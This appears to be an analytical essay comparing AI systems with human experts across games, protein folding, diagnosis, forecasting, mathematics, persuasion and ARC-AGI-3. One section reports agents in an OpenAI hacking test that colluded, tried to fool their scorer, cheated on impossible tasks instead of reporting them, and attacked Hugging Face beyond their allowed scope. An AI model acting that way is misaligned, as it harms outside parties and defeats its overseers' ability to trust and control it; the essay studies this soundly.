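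Go has too many possible continuations for the kind of search Deep Blue used. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016, and professionals now study with programs that they cannot beat in normal play. But these programs have had serious blind spots. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during the games. KataGo normally beats professionals. Pelrine slowly encircled a group of its stones while playing elsewhere on the board, and the program did not defend the group until it was too late. Researchers had found this tactic by training another program to attack KataGo. Thousands of ordinary games had not exposed the weakness because people don't usually play that way.

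AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, is the clearest example of a predictor with no initiative. It takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts the three-dimensional shape that the chain folds into. Biologists have run a blind test of such predictions, called CASP, every two years since 1994. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not published, or are about to measure. They send out the sequences, research groups send back predicted shapes, and assessors compare the predictions with the measurements without knowing which group made each prediction.

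The main score is an average of four percentages:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with values of 75%, 95%, 99% and 100% gets a score of about 92. The organisers treat a prediction that scores around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

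In the 2020 round, AlphaFold's median score was 92.4. On the hardest proteins, which do not resemble any protein of known shape, its median was 87, whereas the best group two years earlier had scored below 60. AlphaFold could look up related sequences and known structures in databases, using a procedure fixed by its programmers. It competed against around a hundred research groups, which had the same databases, any software they liked and several weeks to apply their own judgement. They were therefore a much stronger comparison group than experts working unaided.

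The result also bears on Gwern's argument that systems need to act to think well. AlphaFold ran no experiments and learned mainly from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. Few fields have such a large and accurate record of past work.

Predicting the shape of a single ordinary protein is now routine, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. RNA molecules, large complexes and proteins that switch between shapes remain harder to predict.

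### Diagnosis

Good evidence now supports a narrower version of Dennett's 2015 claim that machines diagnose more reliably than doctors. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models on written cases, including those of 76 real patients from a Boston hospital's emergency department.

For each patient, o1 and two experienced physicians read the record as it stood at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. A score of 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, one scorer answered "can't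 tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

| Point in the patient's visit | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 diagnosed 51 correctly, and the two physicians diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients. The model and the physicians all did worst when the record contained the least information, but the physicians' accuracy fell more. A system can therefore have its largest lead over people on the task it does worst. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) report a compatible result in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, which tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models were weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and stronger at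 settling on a final one.

The scoring was less exact than the percentages make it look, since the two judges gave the same score only 54% of the time. Two physicians from one hospital also cannot represent the profession, much less Dennett's "any human diagnostician".

Brodeur and colleagues also gave o1-preview, an earlier version, 143 diagnostic puzzles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of them, and its first suggestion was correct in 52%. These cases were on the internet, so the model might have seen the answers in training. The researchers found no significant difference between its accuracy on cases from before its training data ended (79.8%) and after (73.5%). But those percentages imply that only about 34 cases came after that date, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from leaked answers. Six other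 cases avoid this problem because they have never been publicly released. On those, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary reference works, though with so few cases the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The gap was widest on five cases about what to do next for a patient. The model's median score was 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary reference works. This comparison is less trustworthy than the emergency one because the physicians' scores came from an earlier study. The new graders marked only the model's answers, so they could not have been blind in the way the emergency judges were.

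An average can also hide the errors that matter most. In another set of cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. The model did not do significantly better than physicians. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* quotes Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who points out that the study doesn't analyse where o1 fails. The model gave the wrong diagnosis for 25 of the 76 patients on arrival. If most of those were elderly people or people who spoke little English, a hospital would need to know, even if the model's average was better than that of any of its doctors.

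In some specialties the models have no clear lead. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave three models and two physicians 125 questions from China's qualifying examination in prenatal ultrasound. The five scores did not differ significantly, though the chief physician's was the highest.

The first draft of the Boston study was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* and claimed superhuman results in every experiment. The published version dropped the word "superhuman", which seems right because several of its comparisons with physicians showed no significant difference. But o1 dates from 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well.

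### Forecasting

Researchers can test a forecasting system on questions about the future, whose answers cannot leak because nobody has them yet. Testing on past events is quicker, but the answers can leak. A search engine may return an article from after the event, and a model cannot reliably set aside information it already has about the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews several claims that models had equalled the best human forecasters and finds that most relied on questions whose answers were already public. One of those results did not hold up on a different set of questions.

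Metaculus (2026), a platform where people publish forecasts, compares bots with professionals on questions whose answers are not yet known. In the first months of 2026, it gave 173 bots 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. The bots could use tools, and the winning bot combined several news and search services with a language model and averaged its forecasts over repeated runs.

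For the main comparison, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the best bots into one and those of the professionals into another. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

score = 100 × ln(b / p)

where b is the probability that the bots gave to what actually happened and p the probability that the professionals gave it. If the professionals said 80% and the bots 65.5%, the bots score about −20, which was their average in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the average was −1.25, equivalent to saying 79% when the professionals say 80%. The margin of error ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the test could not tell the two teams apart.

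The professionals were closer on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Suppose three events all happen. The professionals gave the first two a 95% chance each and the third 30%, while the bots gave the first two 90% each and the third 35%. The bots lose about 5 points on each of the first two but gain 15 on the third, so they come out ahead. Which team is better depends partly on whether someone wants to be slightly closer most of the time or much less wrong occasionally.

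Metaculus also ranked everyone individually by total score, and nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot. The team result was closer partly because combining forecasts removes errors that the bots don't share. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but the forecast that combined all 173 was clearly worse, as expected when most of the added bots are weaker.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. The questions were about events over about four months, such as the price of Brent crude oil. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated that he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups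 that had together raised over $15 million. A year earlier, the bot that Metaculus entered in the summer Cup had come 37th.

The Cup gave points to those whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest. This rewards stamina as well as judgement, because a bot can revise every forecast whenever news arrives, and most human entrants don't have time to do that. The human entrants were also not necessarily the best human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the startups, describes recent tournament wins as more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head tests. A year earlier, the same writer doubted that language models could compete with good forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He attributes this more to capacity than to better judgement, since a system can do in half an hour the research that would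 take him a week.

ForecastBench, a separate test, compares systems with "superforecasters", people who have repeatedly been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Half of the questions are generated from data series, such as share prices, which gives an advantage to programs that can look up thousands of past values. The other half come from prediction markets and similar platforms and include more one-off events. One system ranked above the superforecasters on this second half, the first to do so. The human baseline is the weak point, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has estimated how they would do on newer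 questions. It planned a fresh round for autumn 2026.

These results suggest that the best systems roughly match the best people on questions that resolve within months, but they provide much less evidence about other kinds of questions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers usually need answers to that kind of question. Experts consulted for the essay thought that models had improved at conditional questions but were still behind top superforecasters.

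### Research-level mathematics

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems in Tier 4, the hardest group, to resemble research. Each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. Epoch lets the models run code and search the web because the problems are not public and mathematicians look things up too.

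Scores on Tier 4 have risen quickly. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for the company's newer model of that name.

The last figure, Astra's score, comes from a corrected set of 43 problems that Epoch released in June 2026, because some problems in the original set were faulty. In January 2026, for example, Epoch found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. With a fault like this, even a mathematician who solved every problem could not get full marks. The corrections can explain only part of the rise, because the increase from 13% to 38% happened on the old set.

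Leaked answers are a more serious worry here than in forecasting, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 problems in use when GPT-5.4 appeared, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28, but GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the withheld problems. The difference is not statistically significant, and it is the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. This is good evidence that GPT-5.4 did not benefit from leaked answers, but it does not automatically apply to Astra.

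The earlier runs also show that a score can hide unreliability. Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro twice, and it solved six problems each time. It solved eight different problems in total, but only four of them both times. Someone who needed one of the other four answers would have had an even chance of getting it from a single attempt. A model that scores close to 100% has little room for this kind of variation.

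FrontierMath grades models against an answer key, and no group of mathematicians took the same test under the same conditions. But few if any mathematicians could do well on all of Tier 4, since the problems come from many specialties. If OpenAI's figure is right, Astra out-thinks nearly any individual who might consult it, including most experts, on problems of this kind. The grading program checks only the final answers, so the score doesn't establish that the reasoning behind them was sound. The score also doesn't directly measure performance on open problems, whose answers aren't yet known.

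### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the researchers set the system's goal. They gave it a listener and a position to argue for, and it wrote the messages. The study covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

In the main experiments, listeners rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or a language model, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted about something neutral. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had voted on which proposals to use, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

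The debaters moved listeners 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three debaters then returned to practise against the AI system and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap slightly. Across the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the models' average.

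The models' advantage seems to come mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas a model produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, the models and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all human and machine groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

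The study shows that a model can produce relevant claims far faster than a champion debater, but not that it reasons better about policy. Persuading someone is also different from being right. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners were nearly as likely to suspect an honest partner of making things up as a dishonest one. Inaccurate claims could therefore improve a speaker's result here, whereas wrong answers in chess or protein folding lower the score. Yudkowsky worried in 2012 that a tool might choose its explanations by their effect on the user, and these listeners would have had little defence against that.

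The blinding was weaker than in the emergency cases, since a partner who writes 294 words in under a second is easy to identify as an AI. The researchers did not ask people whether they had noticed, because many took part more than once. They also disabled copying and pasting, so the debaters could not use prepared text as they might in a real campaign. Humans might do better face to face or with people who already trust them.

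In a final experiment, professional fundraisers and a model each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new decision about four and a half months later. After five to ten months, the models' effect on opinions had also shrunk, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

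### The questions people had already asked

The people who wrote the emergency records that o1 read had already talked to the patient, decided which symptoms to record and ordered tests. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* argues that written cases like these favor the model over physicians, and compares the claim that models outdo doctors to saying that calculators have replaced mathematicians. It calls the conclusions of such studies scientifically invalid. That goes too far, because Brodeur and colleagues claimed only that the model did better with text, and a second opinion based on the notes is useful in itself. But the paper is right that people had done a lot of thinking before the model started.

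One of their experiments came close to testing how well a system chooses questions. It asked o1-preview which test a doctor should order next in 136 of the published puzzles. Two physicians judged its choice correct in 87.5% of cases and helpful in another 11%. But a choice counted as fully correct only if it nearly matched what the patient's own doctors had done, so a different test that would have found the disease sooner could be rated no higher than helpful. Like the Google measure that treated the driver's route as the right one, this scoring can show that a system is as good as the experts but not that it is better.

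Forecasting tournaments have a similar limit, because entrants answer questions that someone else has chosen. One question in the summer Cup was whether a hantavirus outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius. The question writer had already noticed the outbreak and decided that its spread was worth forecasting. An entrant who had predicted the outbreak a month earlier would have received no credit for it. Toby Shevlane, co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced models can both formulate and answer their own questions about the future. He sells such systems, and the article gives no evidence that the questions are good.

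A fairer test would give a system and some experts the same material, such as a month of hospital records, and ask each to list the five questions most worth investigating. Judges could rank the lists without knowing who wrote them. But they might prefer questions that resemble their own, so someone would also have to investigate the questions to see which led to useful findings. That could take years, while a program can check a FrontierMath answer in seconds.

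## Experiments and incidents that show what freedom to act adds

In theory the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, but the theory doesn't show how much freedom to act adds. An experiment can measure this by keeping the model fixed and changing only its working conditions, such as how long it reasons before each answer, what it remembers and which tools it has. Comparing one company's chatbot with another's agent doesn't isolate the effect, because the two run on different models. The clearest recent experiments that keep the model fixed use a set of video games called ARC-AGI-3.

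### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games meant to test whether a system can work out what to do. Each game displays a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player may have up to five keys, an undo button and the option to click a cell, and nothing changes until the player makes a move. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys or flowers. Players must experiment to find out what the controls do and how to finish a level, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

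The foundation writes that the player is "never told the objective". That is true of each game, but the instructions to an AI system do state that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The system also sees which level it has reached, so it can tell when something has worked. The games therefore test whether a system can infer a goal that a designer has already chosen. That ability would be useful in a tool whose users ask vague questions, but it falls short of initiative because somebody assigned the task of winning.

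The foundation says humans can solve every game because it tested each candidate game on ten members of the public and kept only the games that at least two of them completed. It did not find that a typical person can complete them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks, because the score also depends on the number of moves:

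level score = (human baseline / system's moves)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 gets 25% and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Credit for beating the baseline is capped, later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

The same total can therefore reflect different weaknesses. A system that finished every level but used 26% more moves than the baseline would score about 63%, while one that matched the baseline on the first four of five levels but never finished the last would score about 67%.

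When the games came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

### What memory adds

In July OpenAI had investigated why its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games. Such models write out private reasoning before they reply, and the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the record grew long, the oldest moves disappeared too.

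OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the amount of text it produced fell to about a sixth of what it had been. Extra computation doesn't explain the improvement, because the better run used less of it. The moves available in the games did not change either, so the gain came from memory. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, and it published only the combined effect of the two settings, so its figures don't show how much each contributed.

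ARC Prize later made a similar comparison itself, using GPT-6 Astra and games outside the public set. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve private reasoning and condense long histories. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings that control how much the model reasons before replying.

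| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Going from low to maximum reasoning effort more than triples the score with the standard harness but hardly changes it with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Much of the extra reasoning in the standard harness probably makes up for lost memory, because a model that no longer has the reasons for its last ten moves must work the game out again.

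Oddly, the table shows that Astra did better in the standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. Without private reasoning, it may have done its thinking in its visible replies, where it could keep the results as notes, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

The better runs were also cheaper. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run with the standard harness. The adapter run still cost about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they completed.

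Neither harness contains hints about the games, so the ability to discover their rules must lie in the model. But in a long game, the model can use that ability fully only if the harness preserves what the model has learned, so the 99.9% is a result for the model and harness together. ARC Prize still defends the standard harness, arguing that it treats every company's models alike and that a truly general intelligence should manage with its own notes. That seems reasonable as a test of note-taking, though the human testers could also remember their recent thinking.

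Astra's two scores also make it easy to exaggerate how fast the models are improving. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still a huge improvement.

Some harnesses give a model more than memory. One built by a team at Duke University lets the model write and run code to search its record of past moves. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation had hired researchers to build such harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. It concluded that success on games the builders had seen does not carry over to new ones. Part of a high score may therefore be due to the people who built the harness.

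A vendor's own score is weak evidence for the same reason. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The higher score would mean much more if the games were new to the harness's builders. The ARC Prize Foundation has itself released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

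### How much of the gain comes from acting

A player cannot win these games by thinking alone, because the opening picture does not show what the controls do. Acting without much thought also scores low. The winning entry in a summer 2025 trial competition was a small network that learned during play which actions changed the picture and tried as many of those as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

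Good reasoning reduces the number of attempts a system needs. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

In a separate set-up, Astra could also run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. This is much like Dennett's Popperian creature, which tests its hypotheses before acting on them. ARC Prize did not give its human testers these tools, so this version of the test gives little evidence of how the model compares with people.

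None of these results depends on the system acting without approval. The games wait for each move, and the scoring counts moves, not time. A person could approve each move Astra proposes and press the key herself, and the score would be the same. As with the engineer and her brackets, a tool can recommend what to try next, although outside a game the situation may change while the person reads the recommendation. The experiments support Gwern's view that interaction is valuable, but they don't show that a system has to be unsupervised to benefit from it.

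### The attack on Hugging Face

A capable system that is free to act may also go beyond what it was asked to do. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a test of hacking ability in which each agent had to break into one particular program through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The instructions made clear that other routes would not count. OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Without being asked to, about 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to some of its systems.

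Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why the agents did it. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and most of the others on GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was not involved and that OpenAI has deactivated the research model.

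Before the Hugging Face attack, the agents had already found a general way to produce the right answers to their test. According to their written reasoning, they expected the scoring program to check how they had got those answers and to fail them for cheating. They spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and the attack grew out of that effort. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they had. Early accounts, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the motive was to steal the test answers, and Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed this too.

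The investigators looked most closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 gave access to the scorer or information about it as a reason for joining. This was the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. They also used AI to sort the agents by motive and had no time to check the results in detail. For their analysis they relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. A model's written reasoning also may not reveal what drives it. Still, the finding fits the agents' behaviour, since they kept working on the scorer long after they had the answers.

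### Initiative or over-pursuit

A commenter on Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. The commenter suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. The motive finding and the design of the test both support this reading. The test's makers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness, which they had not intended. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. One noted that attacking outside systems went beyond its scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

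This resembles Wiener's bottle factory, where a machine ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. But that owner forgot to mention a limit, while OpenAI's instructions included one. The agents' assignment was to break in by a particular route, and they were pursuing a passing score rather than taking that assignment too far. Reinforcement learning rewards passing scores, so they may have learned to do this in training, but how the behaviour arose was outside the investigation's scope.

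Some agents noticed that their task was impossible, which the people who wrote the test did not know. An agent that served the purpose of the test would have reported this, and a tool that did so would have out-thought the test's writers. Instead, these agents treated the discovery as a reason to cheat. The investigators also searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person to the hacking and cheating. They found between three and six, but none alerted anyone, and some wrote that they had no one to tell.

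Other behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of a score. Agents running out of time passed on their notes, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. They assigned one another jobs and made rules about who could veto a plan. Of the 100 agents studied more closely, 21 gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack and 44 showed opportunistic exploration. The investigators paraphrased one agent as writing that it would build something for its intellectual value as well as to help another agent.

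These agents showed plenty of initiative, but mostly in choosing how to reach their goals. In nearly all the examples, the ultimate aim was to pass the tests, even when the agent doing the work did not benefit. Their tendency to help may come from training, since one researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. Samuel would probably have recognised these as subsidiary intentions, derived from goals that people had supplied, though he had expected that derivation to be a reason not to worry.

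The incident also bears on Dennett's test of whether a system can be moved by reasons. One agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to private data, and complied when a third vetoed this as manipulating a real person. But bad reasons also swayed the agents. One was reluctant to sacrifice its own task, but after others appealed to its commitment and to the benefit for hundreds of agents, it wrote that it would go ahead. Many described the attack as out of scope or unethical and still carried on.

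Commenters on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* questioned how independent the investigation was. OpenAI had limited the dates and questions it could cover and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say that, apart from removals they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. A more serious limitation is that they could not run experiments on the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

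To help separate the two readings, researchers could give the same model some solvable tasks and some impossible ones, with a clear way to report impossible tasks and full credit for correct reports. If the model then stayed within its task, over-pursuit of the score would be the better explanation. If it kept working on outside systems after handing in an accepted answer, that would be much better evidence that it had goals of its own.

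The July attack was the most dramatic case, but The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. OpenAI has worked on the problem, and its *Safety overview* describes GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. This is OpenAI's own assessment. A model that stays within scope more often may have fewer aims of its own, or it may just pursue its assigned aim less hard.

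## New results produced by systems that were set the problem

In most of the tests so far, somebody already had the right answer or would have it within months. A system contributes more when it produces a correct result that nobody had. Companies now often report such results, but the reports are easy to misread because a person may have supplied the main idea or picked one good answer out of a thousand bad ones. Judging a report therefore requires knowing who set the problem, what did the searching, what checked the answer, who chose which answers to publish, and whether outsiders agreed.

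### Move 37

The most famous early case comes from the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in March 2016. On move 37, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely play at that stage. Commentators at first took it for a mistake. Lee thought for more than ten minutes before answering, and later lost the game.

AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves, which put the chance of a person playing move 37 of the second game against Lee Sedol at about one in 10,000. A system that only imitated people would almost never have chosen it. AlphaGo also looked ahead and judged the resulting positions with a second network, which had learned from self-play which positions tend to win. The evidence for the move therefore came from the results of self-play games rather than from human examples.

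DeepMind had set the goal of winning, and the rules of Go determined who won. The match was broadcast live, so nobody could have selected the game afterwards. But the rules determine only the result, and nobody has proved that move 37 was the best move or that it won the game. A person can also play a move that no expert expects. In the fourth game, which Lee won, he played one that AlphaGo's network rated about as unlikely as move 37.

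### Programs that write programs

In parts of mathematics, a short program can conclusively check any proposed answer. DeepMind built FunSearch, published in December 2023, to take advantage of this.

One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid without any three forming a line. Each coordinate of a point is 0, 1 or 2, and three points form a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. On a 3-by-3 grid the maximum is four. The card game Set is a four-dimensional version with 81 cards, and the maximum is 20. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and the maximum is unknown. The largest collection anyone had found contained 496.

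Finding a larger collection is hard, but checking one is easy. For any two points, exactly one third point would complete a line, so a program only has to go through the pairs and confirm that this third point is not in the collection. A collection of 512 points has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, which a computer can check almost instantly.

FunSearch doesn't ask a language model for the points. It asks for a short program that gives each point a priority. A fixed routine, which people wrote, then takes the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. The search goes like this:

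```
repeat about a million times:
    pick earlier programs from the store, favouring high scores
    show them to the language model and ask for a better one
    run the new program and check its output
    if it crashes or breaks a rule: throw it away
    otherwise: record its score and add it to the store
```

The language model stays the same throughout, and only the store of programs improves. Most of the programs the model writes are useless, but the checker removes them, as the sea removed bad boats in Dennett's example. One of the surviving programs produced a collection of 512 points, which anyone can confirm by running the check again.

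People supplied the problem, the routine and the checker, so FunSearch did only what it was told. But when its makers read the code it had written for a related problem, they noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They used this symmetry to narrow a later search, which produced an even better result.

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses the same loop with stronger models and can rewrite whole programs. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices, or tables of numbers, that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and a method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. Anyone can check the new method by multiplying out the algebra. Other researchers soon derived a version that needs no complex numbers.

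DeepMind also reported that it tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems, and that the system matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. DeepMind had picked problems that suited the method, so these rates don't apply to mathematics in general. A search of this kind will exploit any flaw in its checker. If the task is to pack circles into a box and the checker allows for rounding errors, the search may find arrangements in which the circles overlap very slightly.

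### Sixty-eight open problems

Many open problems require a proof, which a short program can't check unless someone writes the proof in a suitable form. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof so that a computer can check every step.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that uses Lean on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still unsolved in August 2026, looking for ones that were important as well as hard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a solution to any of the 68 would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

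Epoch gave each model one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. The models had no internet access, but they could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A separate program accepted a proof only if it settled the exact statement Epoch had supplied, so a model could not pass by proving something easier.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the set-up. Counting these, it solved five:

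| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. A disproof means that no such fraction exists.

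No successful attempt cost more than $1,400, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Counting only the successful attempts would make this kind of mathematics seem far cheaper than it is.

The 3% probably understates how often Astra could have found a proof in ordinary mathematical language. A model with a $300 budget may find an argument but be unable to afford translating it into Lean. For an earlier Erdős problem, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page solution. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the solution relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet put into Lean.

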